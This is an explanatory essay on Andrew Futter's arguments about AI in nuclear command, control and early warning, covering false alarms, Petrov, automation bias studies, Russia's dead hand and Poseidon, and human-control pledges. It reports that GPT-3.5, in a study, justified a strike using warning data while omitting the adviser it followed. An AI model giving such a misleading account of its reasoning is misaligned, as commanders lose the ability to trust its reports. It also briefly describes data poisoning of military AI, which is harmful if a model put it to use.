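# Andrew Futter on artificial intelligence and nuclear command, control and early warning

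## Andrew Futter's work and the nuclear systems it concerns

Andrew Futter is Professor of International Politics at the University of Leicester in England. He studies how new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), hypersonic missiles, missile defence, anti-satellite weapons and hacking affect nuclear weapons policy. His writing on AI concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. It also covers the use of AI to find and strike an opponent's nuclear weapons.

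Futter came to Leicester in 2012 after a doctorate at Birmingham, according to his University of Leicester staff page, *Professor Andrew Futter*. Much of his early work was on American missile defence. By the mid-2010s he had turned to studying hacking. He received a research grant on cyber threats and nuclear weapons, wrote a 2016 article that called the modernisation of American command and control a "double-edged sword", and then published the book *Hacking the Bomb* (2018).

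Futter turned to AI later and has written much less about it. In October 2020 he wrote a short essay on AI, autonomy and nuclear stability for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. He drew on it for his fullest treatment of the subject, a section that takes up about two of the fourteen pages of *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (Futter, 2021). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium published this primer for European policymakers in March 2021. In 2022 he published an article in the journal *Survival* on what is new and what matters in disruptive technology. *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age* (Futter, 2022), a paper for a peace organisation in Hiroshima, mentions AI in little more than a clause.

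Since then he has published very little on AI. Leicester's list of his publications to 2023 has no title on the subject. In *The Global Third Nuclear Age*, Futter, Castelli and colleagues (2025) examine nuclear politics in twenty countries. His own book, *The Third Nuclear Age* (2026), is listed for publication on 24 December 2026. The publishers' summaries of both books mention technological change but not AI. His known arguments about AI therefore date from 2020 to 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

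### The Third Nuclear Age

The "Third Nuclear Age" in those titles is Futter's name for the present period. He leads a five-year project on it, funded by the European Research Council, and he and the political scientist Benjamin Zala set out the idea at length in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age* (Futter and Zala, 2021). In their account, the First Nuclear Age ran from 1945 to about 1990, when people worried mainly about war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the Second, attention moved to the spread of nuclear weapons to other states and the risk of nuclear terrorism. The Third combines new and often non-nuclear military technology with renewed rivalry among the United States, Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, India, while older norms of restraint weaken.

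AI is only one part of this picture. *Towards a Third Nuclear Age* (Futter, 2021), a short statement of the idea for Valdai, lists about ten technologies, starting with the use of AI and automation in nuclear planning and including hacking, 3D printing and quantum computing. Futter thinks the whole set puts pressure on deterrence by arriving together.

Futter concedes that the division into ages is Western-centred and that any starting date is somewhat arbitrary, but he defends it as a way of ranking dangers. International Student/Young Pugwash, a network of young researchers on arms control, interviewed 30 officials and experts for *The Third Nuclear Age Report* (2026), and only five had used the term "third nuclear age" or heard of it. Those who use the term also disagree about what follows from it. Kroenig (2024), in *Strategic stability in the third nuclear age*, applies it to a period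 he expects to resemble the Cold War, and he puts less faith in dialogue and arms control than Futter does. These disagreements matter less for AI, since Futter's arguments about warning systems and submarines do not depend on the division into ages.

### From a warning to a launch order

Following a single warning through the American system, which is better documented publicly than most, helps show where software could enter. The United States has more than 3,700 nuclear weapons and controls them through over 250 separate programmes, sensors and pieces of equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The system's designers had to satisfy two conflicting demands: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise.

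Suppose a missile leaves its silo on the other side of the world. Infrared sensors on satellites about 35,800 kilometres up detect the rocket's heat, and ground radars begin to track the missile as it comes over the horizon. Computers combine the data, and officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. This process of detection and assessment is called early warning. The assessment then goes to the president, who confers with senior military and political advisers and reviews a menu of responses that planners wrote in advance, because there is no time to write them during an attack. Decision time is the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment a response is possible. If the president gives an order, the communications network has to carry it to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who must be able to confirm that it is genuine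 before they act.

Software could perform tasks at each of these steps. It could flag an anomaly in the sensor data, merge reports from several command centres, draft or rank the options on the menu, or verify who sent a message. It could also be used outside a crisis, for instance to predict when a missile needs maintenance.

In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, brought together 30 nuclear and AI specialists to rank these uses by risk. They rated maintenance and the simpler kinds of data fusion in early warning as low risk, and planning, targeting and decision support as high risk. Higher stakes, a lack of real data and less chance for a person to check the output all raised a use's risk rating. Placing early warning among the low-risk uses is debatable, because a false alarm begins there.

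### Why hidden forces matter

Futter worries about both NC3 and whether a state's weapons would survive long enough to receive an order. A second-strike force is the part of an arsenal that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate, mostly submarines hidden in the ocean and missiles moved by road or rail. Futter calls such weapons the bedrock of deterrence between great powers, because an attacker that cannot be sure of destroying them dare not strike first.

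Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. A state that could do this reliably might hope to disarm an opponent before it could strike back. Specialists call a situation strategically stable when no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race to build more arms. A good counterforce capability threatens that stability even if nobody uses it, because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them early or to build more.

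Futter argues that most earlier inventions, such as quieter submarines and longer-range missiles, made second-strike forces safer, but that better sensors, faster data processing and more accurate conventional weapons could now make them easier to find and destroy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. On that view, vulnerable forces are a cause of reckless automation as well as a possible result of it.

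### What Futter means by AI and automation

In the 2021 primer, Futter defines AI as code, computer systems and software that can perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. He distinguishes "narrow" AI, which has specific goals and is limited to its programming and the problem it is given, from "general" AI, by which he means software that learns by analysing data and then makes decisions. He adds that general AI in this sense differs from artificial general intelligence, the idea of a superintelligent machine.

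Futter's argument depends on the difference between systems that follow rules and systems that learn from data. He calls the first "narrow" and the second "general", which can mislead because most writers on AI use "narrow" for any system built for a limited task, whether or not it learns. A program that has learned from thousands of satellite photographs to recognise missile launchers is narrow in the ordinary sense but general in Futter's. In a rule-based system, a programmer writes "if-then" instructions, such as "if two independent sensors report a launch, then alert the duty officer". An engineer can read the rules and predict what the system will do. A system that learns from data finds its own patterns, and its designers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

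Futter defines automation as the application of AI to particular tasks, with or without a robot. He treats it as a continuum from automated systems, which carry out a single fixed function, to autonomous systems, which pursue a goal and adjust to their surroundings. On this view, asking whether a nuclear system "has AI in it" is not very useful. Many have had some for decades, in early warning, targeting and delivery, though he notes that most kept a high degree of human control.

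Futter's main factual claim is that in 2021 most AI systems, especially those used in nuclear systems, were rule-based, "principally because they are predictable". He offers no inventory to support this, and secrecy would make one hard to compile. The best later evidence for the United States mostly supports his claim. The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2025 that American nuclear forces used "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, at several points, including to merge data from command centres for early warning. It said the country was probably exploring machine learning, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. These findings come from an unclassified one-day workshop, so they are informed opinion rather than an audit, and they do not establish what Russia or China have done.

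The workshop also pointed to a different reason for the pattern, which was that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI. If commanders stay with rules because they value predictability, they will presumably continue to do so after they replace the equipment, whereas modernisation will remove the obstacle if it is old hardware. The United States was still at a fairly early stage of modernising.

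In a background paper for the same workshop, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of the Federation write that AI in the context of NC3 generally means machine learning, not rule-based software. By that definition, much of what Futter counted as AI in 2021 was not AI. His statement that AI has long been part of nuclear operations is true by his own definition, but it is less reassuring about the systems people now mean by AI.

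The claim about rule-based systems also covers only software inside the nuclear enterprise, but the same leaders receive information from outside it. In *Averting AI Armageddon* (early 2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted classification models, predictive models and generative AI among the military uses of AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, image-recognition models in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance data, or language models that staff use for mission analysis can amplify other inputs to nuclear decisions. An officer could read the output of a warning system built entirely on if-then rules after spending the previous week with intelligence summaries from a machine-learning model. Futter's judgement has therefore held up reasonably well for the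 core of NC3, but it is a less complete guide than it once was to how much machine learning contributes to a nuclear decision.

### Four areas of application

Futter expects AI to spread to four main areas. The first is warning and decision support, where it would collect, clean and analyse data for early warning, targeting plans and a general picture of events. Both superpowers built some automation into their warning systems during the Cold War. He thinks AI could help stability if it gave leaders more time and more reliable information.

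AI could also be used to search for concealed and mobile weapons, most obviously mobile land-based missiles and nuclear-armed submarines. It would process large volumes of data from many sensors, some of them on uncrewed vehicles or in swarms. The same tools might help inspectors verify an arms control agreement.

His third area is weapon guidance, which has long existed in a basic form. Some cruise missiles already navigate by comparing the ground beneath them with a stored map. Greater accuracy could allow conventional warheads to do jobs that once needed nuclear ones, including counterforce strikes. Finally, AI could steer the vehicles that deliver nuclear and other weapons. His main example is Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo. He also mentions a few smaller possibilities, including defending nuclear networks, sabotaging missiles before launch and spreading deepfakes during a crisis.

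Only the first of these areas is clearly within NC3. The others concern finding, hitting or carrying weapons. Futter says he is most worried by applications that could undermine second-strike forces or open new routes to escalation. A machine that decides by itself to start a war, as in films, is not his main concern.

He also listed reasons why adoption would be slow. Systems that learn need huge data sets, and hardly any data exist for some nuclear tasks. For example, nobody has a record of a large missile attack to train on. The data must also be secure, users may not know how the system reached its answer, computing power is limited, and governments want to keep people involved.

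Futter therefore starts from a moderate position. In his view, a much greater nuclear danger or a less stable Europe is "not preordained", and AI and automation might even improve security if states use them properly. He does not estimate how likely the bad outcomes are. In the Hiroshima paper he takes the same view of the nuclear future as a whole, and argues that political decisions about how to apply technology will shape the new era more than the technology itself.

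Futter bases part of his case on the many years that AI and automation have been used in nuclear operations. By his own account, though, those older systems were mostly rule-based, and states chose them because people could predict what they would do. A system that learns from data lacks that predictability, so the older systems' record is weak evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

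## What AI could do to early warning and decision time

Futter claims only that AI in early warning may help nuclear stability if it "increases warning times, reliability and confidence". He does not say what follows if AI increases one of the three without the others, which can easily happen. A system can be fast but wrong, and officers can trust a system more than its record justifies, which makes their extra confidence dangerous.

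The time AI can add is also limited. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and AI can only shorten the part of that half-hour that officers spend merging and interpreting data, which leaves more of it for the president. To gain hours, a system would have to detect preparations before a launch, such as missile launchers leaving their bases. Those signs are much harder to interpret than the heat of a rocket launch, because armies also move launchers for exercises or to protect them.

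Developers are already working on reliability. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss. None of this is evidence that a learning system is now part of the nuclear warning chain, but one may soon work alongside the rule-based software Futter described in 2021.

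### Scarce data and hostile interference

The shortage of training data looks the hardest to remove of the obstacles Futter names. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) explains that collecting more data would not be enough, because nuclear crises are rare and each depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A system trained on peacetime data, or on other kinds of crisis, could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one, and its designers would have no good way to find out beforehand.

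Futter also worries about deliberate interference. He suggests that the software that makes AI-enabled weapons so capable could prove to be their Achilles heel, and that the risk would probably grow as the systems became more sophisticated. He names three methods:

- Hacking means breaking into a system to alter or disable it.
- Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals, so that a system in perfect working order reports something that is not there.
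- Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a system learns from, so that it makes mistakes later, perhaps only in circumstances the attacker has chosen.

Futter does not explain why sophistication should add to the risk. One possible reason is data poisoning, since an if-then program has no training data to corrupt. He gives no example of anyone poisoning a nuclear system. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues more generally that failures seen in civilian AI, including poisoned and badly built data sets, may also occur in conflicts and escalate them.

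Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images, deceive people directly. Futter briefly mentions them as material for disinformation campaigns that could start a nuclear crisis or make one worse. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in his Arms Control Association article on nuclear command that an adversary could fabricate a statement by a political or military leader. He adds that an adversary could use language models to write disinformation aimed at public opinion, at the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war, or at a military's internal messages.

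### Where the time pressure comes from

Futter expects leaders to have less time to decide, but AI is not the main reason he gives. In the 2021 primer, he attributes much of the pressure to hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre in flight. Some fly lower than ballistic missiles, so a state that relies on ground radar may detect them late. But he notes that many ballistic missiles are just as fast, and that the heat of a hypersonic glider should make it easier for infrared sensors to track.

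He sees real-time communications as another source of pressure because they let many more people influence a crisis and let someone destabilise it quickly and cheaply. He also discusses operations that sabotage missiles before launch. An intruder in an opponent's missile systems might set something off by accident, which Futter finds especially worrying where weapons are on high alert. If the opponent discovered the intrusion during a crisis, it might conclude that an attack had begun. Its government would then feel it had less time to wait, even though the missiles would fly no faster.

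His slides for a 2021 talk in Vienna, *"Emerging" Technologies and Deterrence Stability in the 21st Century*, follow the same pattern. Futter lists "compressed decision-making time" under the growing complexity of space and the information environment, and includes faster operations among the general features of the new era. On the AI slide, he mentions data poisoning, hacking, jamming, limited data and unpredictability, but not speed. The common argument that AI itself will hurry nuclear decisions should therefore not be attributed to him, though others make it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz includes the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the dangers that recent studies raise.

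Futter's remedy for cyber risks is to "build time, resiliency and redundancy" into nuclear operations and relationships. He mentions it in a single clause, alongside secure communications and clear signalling, and does not apply it to AI. He also recommends that states make hypersonic weapons slower to launch where possible. These measures mostly change forces and procedures rather than software, and could add more decision time than software can. A government confident that its weapons would survive an attack does not have to decide how to respond while the missiles are still in the air.

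### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then fighter aircraft had taken off. Six minutes is a fifth of an intercontinental missile's flight time, and a larger share for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast.

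On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar made displays show constantly changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines while officers compared the displays with the sensors, found no attack and called off the alert within minutes. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

In both 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked properly and the error arose further along the chain. AI would probably have helped more in 1980, when software that looks for unusual patterns might well have flagged the erratic jumps in the missile count. The 1979 data described a plausible attack because it was written for training, so a filter that checks objects' speed and altitude could have accepted it as genuine. Both times, comparison with sensors unaffected by the fault exposed the error.

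### How far to believe an alarm

A simple calculation shows why even a very good warning system leaves leaders with a hard judgement. The numbers are an illustration; they are not Futter's, and they do not describe any real system. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. If *p* is the chance of an attack in a given period before anyone sees the alarm, then the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

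0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

Suppose that in ordinary times the chance of an attack in any one period is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be right. Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100. Over 10,000 periods the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise only about ten false alarms. About 91% of its alarms would then be right, even though the system had not changed.

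| Evidence | Chance of a real attack in ordinary times | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, from a system with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms, from independent systems | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| One alarm, while an equally good independent system stays silent | 0.01% | 9% |

The starting figure is a political judgement that no sensor can make. It depends on whether the other side has a reason to attack now, what its leaders want and how they understand the crisis. An error in that judgement can outweigh any improvement in the warning system. If a president thinks the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, an alarm that seems 91% likely to be real is in fact about 9% likely to be real. Agahi likewise argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context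 needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat. A deepfake could also do harm without touching a warning system. A fabricated declaration of war would raise the starting figure, and leaders would then believe a false alarm that they would otherwise have doubted.

The bottom rows of the table show that, in the crisis, the chance that an attack is real falls from 91% to 9% if a second system raises no alarm. That holds only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If the same model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw could produce two alarms, and their agreement would mean little. Futter's call for redundancy therefore has to mean independent systems, not just more of them. The false-alarm rate that engineers measure in peacetime also may not hold in a crisis, when an opponent may be jamming sensors, moving forces and testing defences. Messmer expects a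 system trained on other data to go wrong in those conditions.

### Would better information lead to better decisions?

Messmer argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, because a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse data more comprehensively. Short deadlines and high stress are among the main features of a nuclear crisis, and she thinks AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it lengthened the time available. She also warns that a false positive could be devastating when nobody can explain how the system reached it.

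Shanahan accepts that better early warning and more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces could be stabilising, but he thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. He fears AI will give leaders false confidence in what they are told, as errors pass from one connected system to the next and nobody has time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

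An incident in spring 2026 gives that proposal some support. In the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship, and two sources told them that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. That claim goes well beyond CNN's account of a planned boarding that was called off. The incident does show that a military can start preparing to act on a false AI-assisted report before its checks catch the error.

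Slovic and Lin (2026) suggest that accurate information might not be enough either. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge, because it can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. A system would have to pick up early, ambiguous signs like this one to give leaders hours of extra warning.

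Their evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, published as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not increase in proportion to the number of victims. When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

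The experiment did not involve AI, a warning of attack or a deadline, and its participants were members of the public choosing whether to start a nuclear war, so it is weak evidence of what a president would do after an alarm. It is more relevant to software that drafts or ranks the president's options, because adding a worse option made the other option more attractive.

### Checking or acting sooner

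Messmer and Shanahan both want leaders to have more time. The hopeful and the worried disagree about whether leaders would use any extra minutes to check the warning or to act sooner. Futter's condition does not settle this, because an early, reliable and trusted warning could still lead a government to ready its forces faster, and its opponent might detect that.

In 1979 and 1980 the Americans checked the sensors while crews prepared aircraft. In the case of the Chinese ship, the preparations were far ahead of the checking. These cases are too few to settle the question, but an experiment could help. Researchers could give serving officers and officials the same warning in a wargame, let half the teams see it five minutes earlier, and record whether those teams sought another reading or alerted their forces. Some of the warnings would have to be false. Shanahan cautions that no simulation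 can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, so governments' own procedures would be stronger evidence. If better software gave a government five more minutes, its procedures could require confirmation from an independent sensor before the president is asked to decide, or they could move the decision five minutes earlier.

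## Whether a human in the loop keeps control of launch decisions

A human is in the loop when a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. Requiring someone to confirm a warning before the president decides is useful only if that person can disagree with the machine. Futter calls human oversight a "double-edged sword" because the person can fail in two opposite ways.

### Too much trust and too little

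Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. A trust gap is the opposite failure, in which people disregard sound output because they cannot see how the machine produced it. Futter gives each about half a sentence and no example, but there are military cases of both. In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to operators' established habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,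 rejected that output.

Correcting one failure can worsen the other. Suppose a machine makes 100 assessments, 90 of them right, and an officer cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones. If he accepts nine in ten, he will on average accept nine wrong assessments and reject nine right ones. If training only makes him more suspicious, and he accepts half, he will on average accept five wrong ones and reject 45 right ones. He can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling right assessments from wrong ones, which requires other evidence or some understanding of when the machine fails.

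The two errors also have different consequences in a launch decision. A president who believes a false warning could start a nuclear war, whereas one who doubts a true warning can still retaliate if the country's submarines survive. Distrust is therefore the safer error for a state with a secure second-strike force, though this is less clear for a state without one.

### The Petrov incident

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that a missile had left a base in the United States, followed by four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

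Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them by telephone that it was a false alarm. He had no proof when he called, because ground radars could detect incoming missiles only some minutes later. The radars detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

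In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his judgement. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, so five missiles made no sense. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Specialists watching the satellite images could not see a missile. He also said he had been only about half sure. Much of the story rests on his own account, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the attack as real.

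People often tell this story as a good argument for keeping a human in the loop, and it is one, but Petrov's best reason for doubting the warning happened to fit this particular false alarm. The training data that reached American screens in 1979 showed a large attack, and an officer who reasoned as he did would have found it convincing. Petrov also distrusted the system partly because it was new, and an officer who had seen it work correctly for ten years might have believed it.

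### What experiments have found

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in roughly Petrov's position. Each participant read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators for each. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

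One group worked alone. The other participants also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had set the contents in advance. The assessments used the same 25 indicators, so they contained no secret information. Some of these participants got reliable assessments in all four practice crises, while others got an absurdly high risk estimate in one calm crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

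Among participants whose adviser had always been reliable, 11 of 35 (31.4%) launched, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8%) who had no adviser and 4 of 44 (9.1%) who had seen theirs fail. The main result therefore depends on the choices of about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested the effect. There was also no group with a human adviser, and people may defer to any adviser with a good record, in which case the problem is not specific to machines.

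Tao recommends showing operators a serious AI failure during training, because seeing one failure brought launches back to the level of the group without an adviser. This is the study's most practical finding, but it covers only automation bias. No crisis in the summary tests the reverse case, in which the indicators look harmless and the adviser is right to warn. Participants who had seen the adviser fail might also have ignored a true warning.

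Asking a second AI model to check the first might not help. Tao gave the same crises to two language models that are now several generations old. One of them, GPT-3.5, never launched in the last crisis when it had no adviser, but launched in nine of ten runs when the adviser had been reliable. In five of those nine runs it justified the strike with the warning data and did not mention the adviser, which would have misled a commander who asked for its reasons.

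Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and most could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because the advice was often right and a change was not necessarily a mistake.

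The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues measured error directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and comparing them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. When the AI advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background and skill in the practice rounds. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so some of the gap may reflect what people learned about AI between the two surveys.

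There is some evidence, though weaker than it looks, that training can reduce automation bias without widening the trust gap. Despite their caution, the cadets apparently rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets should have had about 524 easy rounds with an AI adviser, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to cover nearly all of them, including rounds in which a cadet was already right and kept the answer, which would not show distrust of the AI.

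Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-judged trust, which it would be if the label indicated better advice, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. A nuclear warning system could also be described as extensively tested after thousands of simulated attacks, even though it had never been tested against a real one.

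Futter recommends that specialists educate policymakers about AI and its risks, so that leaders at the highest level understand them. But in the nine-country experiment, people who knew a little about AI relied on it more than people who knew almost nothing. A short briefing could therefore make an official trust AI more without making them better at judging when to trust it. This is only a possibility, because the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not teach anyone. Practice with a system that sometimes fails looks more promising than a briefing.

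Futter adds that education would probably involve private companies, because they do much of the important development, but he does not say what they should do. They could help by providing a record of the conditions in which their systems have failed. An officer needs this information to judge a particular output, and a general assurance of extensive testing does not provide it.

### The school strike in Minab

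The pace of real operations is harder to reproduce in an experiment. In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

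Until it does, nobody outside can say whether Minab was a case of automation bias. The press reports also describe different kinds of failure. If the database still listed the building as a military site, an attentive officer who didn't especially trust computers could have approved the strike. If someone warned that it was a school and the staff preferred the software's output, that would closely fit Futter's description. In either case, a person approved the target if the military followed its normal procedure.

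### The dead hand and Poseidon

Two Russian systems come closer to removing humans from launch decisions. The first is Perimeter, widely known as the "dead hand". The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s because it feared an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Futter mentions it only in a footnote, as the most notable example of automation in Cold War warning systems, though its main purpose was to make sure a launch order got through.

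According to former Soviet officers and designers, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then checked sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes and shock waves, and tested whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. These sources say the designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it.

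The dead hand may even have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who was confident that retaliation would follow anyway could wait to see whether a warning was real. The danger was false positives, because officers cut off from their commanders after a nuclear accident or a limited strike would have had very little other evidence.

Futter names Russia's Poseidon torpedo as the one exception to the nuclear states' apparent determination to keep a human in the loop. Poseidon, which he also calls by its earlier name, Status-6, is nuclear-powered and has a nuclear warhead. Russia designed it to cross an ocean and attack a coast. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

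Poseidon is an odd exception, because a person presumably still decides to launch it. It differs from an intercontinental missile in what happens after launch. The missile cannot be called back, but it flies for only half an hour and its target is fixed. Poseidon could travel for days at depths that radio signals barely reach, steering around obstacles and pursuers by itself. If the war ended in the meantime, the government that launched it might have no way to stop it. How much its software would decide on the way is not publicly known.

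### Futter's ban and the pledges since

Futter's main recommendation is that European leaders and the EU work towards a ban on deploying autonomous nuclear weapon systems. He thinks the ban would probably need "a very narrow definition to be technologically viable", but he does not give one. Since he counts even the map-matching guidance of cruise missiles as a basic form of AI, a broad ban would cover weapons that nuclear states have had for decades.

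A narrower ban could cover only systems able to launch a nuclear weapon without a human order. It would not affect existing arsenals, but it would permit Poseidon and the dead hand as the former officers describe it. To include Poseidon, negotiators would have to define how much autonomy a weapon may have after launch, and the ban might then also cover future cruise missiles.

Governments have had similar trouble with conventional weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, after opposition from the United States and Russia, further talks in November produced a weaker agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding.

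No state has adopted Futter's ban, but several have made promises about human control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have a broader policy that also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, and the United States used almost the same words in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, took note of the American, Chinese, French and British statements and urged others to make similar ones. Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers missing from that list.

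| Commitment | What people must control | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China |
| French–British policy | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | France and Britain |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |

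The resolution is not legally binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

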